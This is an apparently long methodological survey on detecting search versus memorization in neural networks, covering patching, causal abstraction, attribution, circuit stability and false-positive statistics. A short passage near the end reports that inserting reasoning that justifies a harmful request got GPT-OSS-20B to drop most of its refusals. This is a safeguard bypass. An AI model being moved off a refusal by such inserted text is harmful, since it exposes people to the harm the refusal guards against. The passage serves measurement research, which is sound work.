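Telling a memorizer from a searching network takes a patch that changes an intermediate result of the search and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It begins with a precise guess about the algorithm, for example:

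1. Let *X* be the node with an edge to the goal.
2. Let *Y* be the node with an edge to *X*.
3. Answer *Y*.

On the clean prompt with goal G, *X* is E and *Y* is C. Now take a source prompt in which D and E have exchanged names:

A → B → E → F
A → C → D → G

The goal is still G and the answer is still C, but *X* is now D. If the researcher patches this *X* into the clean run, the algorithm answers B, because the edge into D comes from B in the clean graph.

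The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network by copying the activation that supposedly holds *X* from the source run to the clean run. If the network works backwards in this way, it should also answer B, even though it answers C to each prompt on its own. Copying a finished answer or the goal from the source run would still give C, because both prompts have the same answer and the same goal.

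A memorizer could still answer B if the patch recreated a prompt it has stored. Combining the last two edges of the source prompt with the rest of the clean prompt gives the edge-swapped prompt from before. Taking the middle two edges from the source prompt instead gives another valid prompt whose answer is also B. The researcher should make sure that the network has memorized the clean and source prompts but neither of these mixtures. A memorizer then has no stored row with the answer B, while a searching network can produce B without one.

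Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network's patched answer matches the algorithm's. It needs a baseline. If the algorithm predicts no change in half of the pairs, an activation with no influence on the answer scores 50%. Such an activation scores zero on pairs like the one above, where the algorithm's prediction differs from both original answers.

Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network with the same result. In practice, researchers test only values that arise on real inputs. (Brinkmann and colleagues' causal scrubbing applies similar reasoning to swaps that should leave the answer unchanged.)

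A network need not keep *X* in neurons of its own, so the researcher also needs an alignment map, which translates activations into a form where *X* has its own slots. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes it as a learned bijective function, meaning that each activation has exactly one translation and the researcher can translate it back. With φ as the map, the intervention has three steps:

1. Compute φ(*h*) for the activation *h* in both runs.
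2. Replace the slots for *X* in the clean run's version with those from the source run.
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation, and continue the run.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way to find φ, trains the map by gradient descent so that the patched network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. DAS therefore optimizes the map to produce the result the researcher is looking for.

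### Patches through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such training can go wrong even when the map is very simple. They patched a single direction **v** in the activations. If *p* is how far an activation extends along **v**, the patch is:

patched activation = clean activation + (*p* in the source run − *p* in the clean run) × **v**

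Their smallest example is a network with three hidden numbers. An input *x* produces the hidden numbers (*x*, 0, *x*), and the network adds them up with weights 0, 2 and 1, so it outputs *x*. The first hidden number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes *x* to the output.

With a clean input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the clean activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 0×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, which matches the source input exactly, even though the patch doesn't change the third number, the one that carries the input to the output. Instead, the patch uses variation in the disconnected first number to activate the second, a pathway that is dormant on every real input.

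Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward step in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

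The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that carries the signal in that feed-forward step, and for another in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds its results to. They tested both directions on names and sentence templates they had not used in training. The table shows the average drop in the model's preference for the right name. A drop of 100% means the preference is gone, and a negative figure means it grew.

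| Patch | Feed-forward step | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at the site | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward step, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The step compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input cannot affect its output. The effect was even stronger when the researchers computed the patch with random weights instead of the layer's own. They concluded that the direction has more to do with the layer's position in the network than with its contents.

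On graphs, a similar false alarm could occur in a network that follows a local rule. Its activations may well differ when a distant edge changes, even if no later layer uses the difference. DAS could combine that unused difference with a dormant direction that pushes the answer from C to B, and the researcher would conclude that the network looks three steps ahead. A trained local-rule network with open attention is a better test for this false alarm than the control with blocked attention, where no information about distant edges reaches the final token.

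Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, and that a patch that uses this reveals something about the network's geometry. They also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak, because the feed-forward patches changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, while the model gets 91.6% of such sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring shifts in the scores, arguing that several components usually share such a signal, so one that shifts the scores halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

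Wu and colleagues' most specific objection is that the test for an illusion also classifies as illusory a direction that everyone accepts, which in the three-number network is the third number. If its disconnected part is removed and the remaining direction is left at its shorter length, the patch from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. Makelov and colleagues instead rescale the direction to length one, and the patch then gives the full 5 on this network. But the illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so the rescaled test cannot tell the two apart here. The objection therefore has some merit, though not for the reason given in the reply.

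The random-weights result matters more for search detection than the choice of word. Such a direction is not evidence that the layer learned to compute anything, whether or not it is a real part of the network's geometry.

As a more general check, Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same site. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Standard DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to pick such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, patching one learned direction just before the output moved the verdict on film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire prompt did. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the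 entire prompt, its effect came close to that target in fourteen models.

By this standard, the 46.7% effect in the feed-forward step is suspicious because patching all the activations there gives −8%. The 140.7% effect in the residual stream is also suspicious, but to a lesser degree, and Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence that this direction is genuine. An excess shows that the size of an effect is unreliable, but not that the whole effect is spurious. The check can also miss a dormant pathway, as in the three-number network, where the illusory patch and the whole-activation patch both raise the output by exactly 4.

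### Alignment maps that fit random networks

DAS usually restricts the map to a rotation of the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The two most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that would produce it.

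These two assumptions explain why the test becomes uninformative. If the activation still identifies the input, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. In the running example, the map could decode the edge list from a lookup network's activations and compute the route itself, so the search would take place in the map.

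The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and it does not cover networks that fail the task. Sutter and colleagues addressed both gaps with experiments. They first trained maps of increasing complexity on a small network with random weights, on the task of deciding whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like those about Mary and John. Non-linear maps reached 100% on versions of every size with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every step, including step zero.

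One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same model, linear maps scored well only as the model learned the task, as a useful test should. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers had found no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but it also describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are clearly non-linear. Controls for graph search are small networks too, so a linear map might miss a real search in them. Using only linear maps doesn't rule out false alarms either, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that IIA with linear maps exceeded the network's own accuracy.

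Another reply is to require the map to work on names or labels it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. A graph version could train the map on prompts with half of the node labels and test it on the other half, as long as the network itself was trained on all of them. This should expose a map that has memorized particular nodes, but a map that has learned a general way to find routes could still pass.

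The most direct safeguard is to train the same kind of map, with the same capacity and amount of data, on a network that has memorized its prompts. If the backward-search algorithm fits that network as well as it fits the searching one, the score is not evidence of search.

### Many explanations of one network

Even without a flexible map, a perfect score for one algorithm does not rule out another. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this on a network small enough to check nearly every possibility. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

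The researchers first tested every circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. They found 45,543 in all, an average of about 536 per circuit. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where either one had an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

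The ambiguity grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one placement, and none had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, but still left more than one.

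These were tiny networks without attention, so the counts are little evidence of how many explanations a transformer would have. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

They discuss several responses. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Preferring the simplest circuit has limited value, because very different circuits can be almost equally simple. Stricter criteria would also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

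The first solution doesn't work for a search detector, because whether the network searches is the question being tested. If a backward search and a lookup table both fit with an IIA of 100%, the data don't support the conclusion that the network searches. Researchers should therefore score at least one lookup algorithm and one local rule alongside the search algorithm, using the same kind of map for each and pairs of prompts on which their predictions differ.

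### Two sufficient pathways

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of this ambiguity. An input *X* is either 0 or 1, and two internal components, called P and Q here, each copy it. The output is 1 if P or Q is 1, so it always equals *X*, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

To test an explanation by ablation, the researcher keeps the components it names and sets the others to zero. The network gives the right output every time whether the researcher keeps only P, only Q, or both. Preferring the smaller explanation rules out the one that names both, but leaves P and Q tied. Swapping P and Q changes nothing in the network, so there is no reasonable basis for preferring either one.

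Setting a component to a chosen value settles the matter. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the input is 0.

| Explanation | No intervention | P set to 1 | Q set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only P matters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Q matters | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting P to 1 gives it the value it would have on the other input, so this is an interchange intervention. Adding such interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. Without them, the correct conclusion is that either pathway is enough.

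Now suppose that P is a stored table and Q is a search that works only over short distances. On a memorized prompt with a short route, both favour B. Networks usually add up such contributions, so suppose for illustration that the table adds 3 to the logit difference and the search adds 2. The network still answers B if either one is removed. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether the network searches, depending on whether they kept only the search or only the table.

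Next, the researcher replaces each contribution with its value from a prompt where both pathways favour C:

- With the search replaced, the total is 3 − 2 = 1. The answer stays B, and the effect is 4 of the possible 10 points, or 40%.
- With the table replaced, the total is −3 + 2 = −1. The answer changes to C, and the effect is 60%.

Both pathways matter, but a detector with a 50% threshold reports only the table. IIA would also miss the search because it counts only changed answers. On a new prompt with a short route, the table contributes nothing, and the same patch to the search has an effect of 100%. Testing on new prompts as well as memorized ones would therefore reveal the search. Because this network does search, it is not a negative control, and a report of search in it is correct.

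In this example, the researcher knows where the two pathways are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it an open problem to find interventions that separate such pathways in larger networks, where a pathway may be active only in some contexts.

### Searches that ablation misses

Backup pathways can hide a real search in the same way. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work on the hydra effect in large language models, where later components that are normally idle took over when researchers removed an earlier one. For example, in the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 Small has backup heads that behave somewhat like the heads that normally copy the name.

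A graph network might search backwards from the goal and also merge sets of reachable nodes forwards from the start. If a researcher ablates the backward search, the forward process still gives the right answer. Accuracy doesn't drop, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the backward search played no part, or even that the network doesn't search.

Patching in a conflicting value often works better than removal, as the example with P and Q shows, but Makelov and colleagues note that changing an activation can also trigger a backup. The researcher can hold the suspected backups at their values from the clean run so that they cannot respond to the patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz similarly freeze the attention patterns after a patch to see how much of its effect depends on them.

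Researchers can also patch or remove several components together. A six-layer network with one attention head and one feed-forward step per layer has 12 components, which makes 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Testing them all makes researchers more likely to find a backup, but it also makes it more likely that some combination passes the threshold by chance.

The positive controls should therefore include networks that can reach the answer in more than one way. Until a method has detected the search in such networks, an ablation that leaves a network's accuracy unchanged is weak evidence that the network is a negative control.

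## False alarms from attribution and circuit reconstruction

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every component it tests. Attribution estimates the same effects much more cheaply. One common version compares a clean prompt with an altered one:

score = (value on the clean prompt − value on the altered prompt) × gradient

The value can belong to an input token or a component inside the network. The gradient is how fast the output changes when that value changes slightly. The output is again *z*, the score of B minus the score of C.

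In the running example with goal F, high scores on the edges A to B, B to D and D to F would suggest search, especially if the other arm scored low. Attention that seems to trace the path backwards, from F to D in one layer and from D to B in the next, would also suggest search. Brinkmann and colleagues could follow this kind of backward path in their tree network because the attention was concentrated enough to show which token each head was copying from. But attention maps can mislead. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that in some layers of its networks, a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the information came from that one.

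### The same picture without search

A heuristic-only network might step to the goal if it is adjacent and otherwise avoid dead ends. With the edge from C to E removed, this network correctly answers B for goal F. To do so, it has to find the edges that leave A, including A to B, and check that B has an outgoing edge, which is B to D. It can check whether the goal is adjacent by looking up the edge that ends at F, which is D to F. It has then used every edge on the path from A to F without joining them into a route.

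A network that has memorized its prompts can produce an even cleaner picture. Suppose it has stored both prompts of an edge-swap pair and answers B to one and C to the other. Integrated gradients, a popular attribution method, averages the gradient along a straight line from the altered input to the clean one. Its scores add up to the total change in output, and any token that is the same in both prompts scores zero. If *z* rises from −4 to +4, the scores on the two distant edges that changed must therefore add up to 8. The same is true of any network with those outputs, so this total doesn't show how the network computed them.

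In a small graph, attribution scores can also highlight the correct path by chance. The path to F contains three of the six edges, so random scores would rank a path edge first half the time and all three above the rest one time in 20. The branching graph used for probes is a better test because its path, A → B → D → J → F, has four of 14 edges, and random scores would rank those four first only one time in 1,001. The most informative edge is D to J, because neither the dead-end rule nor a lookup of the edge before the goal needs it.

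### Saliency maps that survive randomization

Researchers first met this problem in image recognition. Saliency maps show attribution scores as pictures, with the most important pixels brightest. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps from trained networks before and after randomizing their weights, layer by layer from the output down. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same maps no matter how many layers had random weights. Their maps resembled the output of a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a network.

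A bird remained recognizable in the integrated gradients maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input and the input's own shape dominates the map. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomization began. On graphs, a researcher should therefore check whether an edge favours B or C, and not just whether its score is large.

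Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they fit more than 95% of the training examples. These networks had to memorize, so they were an early version of the random-answer control. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The Integrated Gradients map changed more, but the digit was still clear enough that an analyst might have accepted the map as a real explanation. The maps came from test images, on which these networks performed at chance. A version of this test for graphs should use the prompts the control memorized, so that each graph has a stored answer to explain.

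Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that trained and random networks produced similar maps partly because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so both networks might highlight it, even if the trained network's map is correct. They built tasks in which the relevant part was only one of several objects, such as an espresso next to a baboon. Guided Backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. They concluded that the randomization test may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help researchers choose between methods.

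Their approach suggests an easy control for graphs. A researcher could train a network on the same prompts to output whichever neighbour of A has the lower number. The researcher would then know the correct attribution map, because only the edges that leave A affect the answer. If the method still highlights the whole path to the goal, its output reflects the prompt rather than the network's computation.

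### Attribution graphs for pathfinding

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* applied a more elaborate form of attribution to pathfinding. The researchers trained a five-layer transformer, then trained transcoders, which replace its feed-forward steps and break the activations into a small number of active features. They scored how much each feature contributed to the answer and drew the strongest contributions as a graph. In one example, the path ran from 4 to 5 to 7, and the tracing showed the network combining the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7) before it answered 5.

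This could be either a two-step search or a lookup of the edges at both ends, because one edge touches the start and the other touches the goal. The network might also have stored the edge from 4 to 5, since the training graphs were all parts of one larger graph. Given only a single node, such networks could name its neighbours with high precision. In wider networks, the node's input embedding was enough to recover all of its neighbours.

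In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, traced the same kind of path in a network that was 98% accurate and drew a more cautious conclusion. They attributed the answer to associations between tokens rather than to explicitly retrieving relations, checking connectivity and composing a shortest path. Neither reading rules out the other, since a parallel search would also begin by combining edges that share a node. Better tests would be to trace a path with a middle edge that touches no neighbour of either endpoint, or to repeat the tracing on a heuristic-only network.

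### Unstable circuits

Researchers often find a circuit by scoring every connection between the network's components and keeping the highest-scoring ones. They usually call these connections edges, but here "edge" means an edge of the graph in the prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes the scores with the formula above. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients to handle outputs that change nonlinearly.

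*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the resulting circuits vary across 100 resampled datasets for each task. It compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average index across three language models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

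Changing the settings could matter much more. In one task, a circuit of 10 connections shared only three with a reference circuit of 28, an index of 0.086. Yet the two circuits reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, disagreeing with it on 20% and 19% of inputs. Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When the researchers computed exact effects in GPT-2 Small, a connection's effect still varied between prompts by about half its average. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the variation often exceeded the average.

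Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is at least 0.8. They note that instability could mean there are several equally good explanations, but doesn't prove it, since some of the instability may be noise. Stability is not evidence of search, because a lookup network could yield exactly the same circuit every time. Instability mainly gives a researcher more chances to find a search-like circuit. If seven settings each have an independent 5% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one does is about 30%.

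More recently, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced CEAP, a method that reduces one source of this noise. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, while CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change at that step. Suppose an activation stays at zero while its gradient is 1, then rises to 10 once the gradient has fallen to zero. Over these two steps, EAP-IG gives it a score of 5, while CEAP correctly gives it zero because the activation's change never affected the output. In tests with several language models, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's, and often more stable.

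A better score did not remove the differences between kinds of prompts. For GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. On graphs, a heuristic-only network might similarly use the edge before the goal on some prompts and the dead-end rule on others. Averaging its scores over all the prompts would highlight edges at both ends of the path, and the resulting circuit would look like a search that the network does not carry out on any prompt.

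### Testing a circuit against chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to the original performance.
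- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

Two circuits that other researchers wrote as programs and compiled into transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers discovered in trained networks, one passed two tests, one passed only minimality and two passed none. In one of the two that passed none, about half the connections could be removed without making the circuit any less faithful to the network.

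Shi and colleagues also devised easier tests that compare a circuit with 100 random ones from the same network. The discovered circuits reproduced the network's behaviour much better than random circuits of similar size. This shows that a circuit stands out from others in its network, but not what it computes. The stored tables in a lookup network could form a circuit that passes all of these tests. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests when there is too little evidence against it, so a poor circuit could pass if too few examples are used.

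### Reconstructing a path-merging algorithm

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* comes closer to testing for search itself. Its researchers were looking for the layer-by-layer merging of reachable sets, which can double the size of each set at every layer. The sets may also run backwards and hold the nodes from which a given node is reachable. For each prompt, the researchers tried to reconstruct this algorithm from the network's attention:

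1. Run the network and record its activations, attention weights and output scores.
2. In the last layer, take each attention weight through which the final token receives information. Set it to zero, and separately raise it to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the score of the network's answer by more than 0.4, mark that attention operation as important.
3. Make the same changes in the earlier layers. Mark an operation as important if it lowers the answer's score by more than 0.4, or if it changes the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than √*d*/20, where *d* is the network's width.
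4. Find out what each important operation depends on. Replace one node label at a time with a label absent from the prompt, or erase one position, while holding earlier attention fixed. If the match between the two tokens involved changes by more than √*d*/10 in the expected direction, the operation depends on that label or position.
5. Assemble the pieces from the first layer up. Each token starts with only its own label and position. An operation counts as explainable if its two tokens already hold everything it depends on, and the receiving token then gains that information. Finally, drop every operation that has no explainable route to the answer.

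The researchers then kept only the remaining operations that merged paths or copied from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. They counted a prompt as explained if, for every node on the correct path, an unbroken chain of merges carried information from that node's token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer. In the running example, one layer might merge B with D and D with F, the next might join these sets at D, and a later one might pass the result to the final token.

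They analysed 2,000 unseen prompts per network, 100 from the naive distribution and 100 at each lookahead from 1 to 19 on balanced graphs. The table gives the share of prompts explained, followed by the network's accuracy, both in per cent.

| Network trained on | Lookahead 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced graphs | 99 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 99 / 96 | 93 / 99 | 92 / 98 |
| Balanced graphs, lookahead up to 12 | 76 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 95 / 84 | 84 / 50 |
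| Naive graphs | 100 / 99 | 88 / 26 | 52 / 33 | 43 / 52 | 67 / 52 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 5 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |

On naive test graphs, the method explained 97%, 100% and 99% of prompts for the three trained networks and 5% for the untrained one. The paper gives no detection rates for the network trained on star graphs.

### What the untrained control leaves open

The method reported path merging in the untrained network on only 10 of 2,000 prompts. The architecture, the prompts and random attention patterns are therefore not enough to trigger such a report. This is a strength, because many attribution methods have failed the same test.

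Unlike an untrained network, a heuristic-only network has learned to match labels, and matching the B in "A to B" with the B in "B to D" looks exactly like a path merge. On a three-step path, the dead-end rule can bring A, B and D together, and looking up the edge before the goal can bring D and F together. If the final token collects both sets, every node on the path has reached it. The method might then report search, depending on how it classifies the last copy. At a lookahead of one, the rule "step to the goal if it is adjacent" is enough to solve the task, so the 99% and 100% detection rates there are not evidence of search. The paper's only control is the untrained network, so the paper does not show how often the method would falsely report search in a heuristic-only network.

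The network trained on naive graphs seems to have been guessing on balanced graphs, yet the method reported path merging on between 43% and 88% of the prompts. In a balanced graph, the start has at least one wrong branch about as long as the right one, and there can be as many as fit within 41 nodes. If each possible number of branches is equally common, picking a branch at random would be right about 25% of the time at a lookahead of 5, 36% at 10, and 50% at 15 and 19. The network's accuracies of 26%, 33%, 52% and 52% are very close to these rough estimates. At a lookahead of 5, if the accuracy and detection samples are comparable, then on at least 62% of prompts the network was wrong and the method still reported path merging.

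These may not be false alarms. The naive network had learned to handle short lookaheads, so it may have merged sets along the longer paths and then failed to use them. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 shows a similar gap at 19, where it too was at chance, and it had certainly learned a multi-step method. Or the criterion may be too easy to meet. It is met whenever information about the correct path reaches the final token, so a network that collected information about every branch would pass even if it couldn't tell them apart. Applying the criterion to the wrong branches would help decide between these explanations. If the method "explains" a wrong branch as often as the right one, its output is weak evidence of how the network chose.

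The paper's second measure, the share of merges that are maximal, separates some of these cases. A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. At a lookahead of 5, 73% of merges were maximal in the balanced network but only 23% in the naive one. However, in the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, the share was still 78% at a lookahead of 19, where the network was guessing, so this measure would not have revealed that failure.

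### The fallback and the discarded operations

When no operation in the last layer passes the threshold of 0.4, the method marks the operations that lower the answer's score the most, however small their effect. It therefore always marks something to explain, even in a network whose answer barely depends on any single operation. A network that has learned to give both neighbours a probability of one half could easily be such a network.

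The fallback can create false alarms, but it also makes the result for the untrained network more impressive, because the method had operations to work with and still almost never found a chain. The paper does not report how many prompts needed the fallback, or whether the ten detections in the untrained network came from it. A researcher testing controls should report both, and should repeat the analysis with "no important operation" counted as no search. The threshold also affects networks differently. A drop of 0.4 cuts the odds of an answer against any alternative by about a third, and in a memorizing network with very large output scores, many operations may pass the threshold while hardly affecting the network's choice.

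Discarding operations is a more serious problem. Suppose a network has 40 important operations, of which six form a chain of merges and 34 do something else. The method drops the 34 and counts the prompt as explained, even if those 34 determine the answer. Ignoring some operations is reasonable because a network can use other methods alongside search. Brinkmann and colleagues' network searched and also used a local rule, and the path-merging paper acknowledges that its networks may use other algorithms or heuristics on some prompts. But keeping only the operations that fit the hypothesis can show that merging is present without showing that it produces the answer.

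One remedy is to report how many important operations the filter removes. A stronger one is to keep only the chain, replace everything else with activations from the edge-swapped prompt, and test whether the network still gives its original answer. Both checks also need to be run on trained controls, which small graphs make practical. The number of runs grows with the square of the prompt length. The seven-node graph needs 23 tokens in the paper's format, so it would take about 1/31 as many runs per tested feature as the original 128 tokens.

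## Calculating and reporting the false-positive rate

The false alarms described so far show that probes, patches and circuit reconstructions can all indicate search where there is none. To measure a particular method's false-positive rate, a researcher has to run it on many controls and count the false alarms. A few common mistakes can make this rate look far lower than it is.

The procedure has five steps:

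1. Write down the list of controls and a decision rule that turns the method's output for one network into a yes or a no.
2. Run the whole pipeline on every control, including any step that trains a probe or an alignment map, picks a layer or filters prompts.
3. Record one result per network.
4. For each type of control, divide the number of networks in which the method reported search by the number tested, and calculate an upper bound.
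5. Apply the same rule to networks known to search.

A usable rule might be "report search if patching the two distant edges after the second layer has an average effect above 50% over 300 pairs of prompts". In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's pretraining, the researchers fixed their test criteria by committing every metric, threshold and prediction to version control before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read it. If a test's instrument failed a validity check, they counted the test as neither passed nor failed.

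A false-positive rate should be reported with the number of controls on which the analysis failed. If the analysis crashes on two of 20 controls and reports no search in the other 18, the result is 0 out of 18, with the two failures listed beside it. They are listed because the rate would have been 2 out of 20 if the analysis had run on those two controls and reported search in both.

### Why the rule comes first

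In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) ran a patching test on a network that could not have learned the intended method. They trained two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. For one copy, every training prompt included the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns. The other copy was trained without schemas and had to infer the names from the request. This second copy still got 93.5% of the names right on test prompts without a schema.

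The researchers then made 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. For each pair they checked whether the change shifted the network's preference between two answers, whether patching that word's activation at a single layer recovered at least 90% of the shift, and whether the same layer worked across pairs. The network trained with schemas passed all three checks on 76% of pairs, and the network trained without schemas passed all three on 59%.

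The paper does not set a cutoff for deciding whether the second result is a false alarm. A rule that reports schema use when more than half of the pairs pass would flag both networks. A cutoff of 70% would flag only the right one, but a researcher who picks it after seeing 76% and 59% is guaranteed to separate the two. When Habibi and colleagues varied the thresholds inside their checks, the gap between the networks stayed at 10 to 20 points. They say that setting thresholds systematically will require control tasks with known mechanisms.

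Part of the 59% may come from the second check, because patching the one changed word in an early enough layer nearly recreates the other prompt, as patching the goal does on graphs. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the passes in the network trained with schemas.

### Counting networks, not prompts

The false-positive rate is the fraction of control networks that the detector flags, so running a thousand prompts through one network still gives only one control. Every prompt runs through the same weights, so a quirk in those weights that triggers the detector on one prompt will probably trigger it on many others.

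Suppose that one lookup network in ten has such a quirk and sets off the detector on every prompt, while the other nine never do. The true rate is 10%. A researcher who tests a single network on 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no alarms at all. Treating the prompts as independent would then give an upper bound of 0.3%, about a thirtieth of the true rate. (This example is invented, as are the other worked figures below unless they come from a named study.)

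More prompts are still useful, because they make the result for each network more precise. Ma and Rui calculated a confidence interval for each probe from the number of test examples, which was 200 sequences for ordinary text, their negative control. Such an interval measures the uncertainty in a probe's accuracy on one language model, but not how much the accuracy would vary between models.

Several checkpoints from one training run are not separate controls, and comparisons between runs can overlap. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measured how much fine-tuned networks differ by chance, using six pairwise comparisons among four training runs. The paper reports both numbers because six pairs that share four runs carry less information than six independent pairs.

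The same problem affects the results of *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. Its combined criteria accepted none of 72 worthless candidates, which would put the false-positive rate below 4.1% if the candidates were independent. But the candidates came from 24 constructed systems, three from each. Counting systems instead of candidates raises the bound to 11.7%.

### How many controls are enough

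If a detector raises no alarms on *n* independent controls of one type, the upper bound on its false-positive rate at 95% confidence is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 controls, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is 13.9%. A detector with a true rate of 13.9% would still produce this result 5% of the time, so the result does not rule that rate out.

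| Controls without an alarm | Rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single alarm raises the bound considerably. One alarm in 20 controls gives an observed rate of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 21.6%.

For a clean result, the upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, used it to reassess a result about GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model. Inserting reasoning that justified a harmful request had failed to stop the model from refusing in all seven cases, which made its refusals look irreversible. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the insertion's success rate at 43% (the exact formula gives 35%). When Reblitz-Richardson tried a graded series of such insertions, the strong version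 changed six of ten refusals, and five of ten in a replication.

### Many tests on one network

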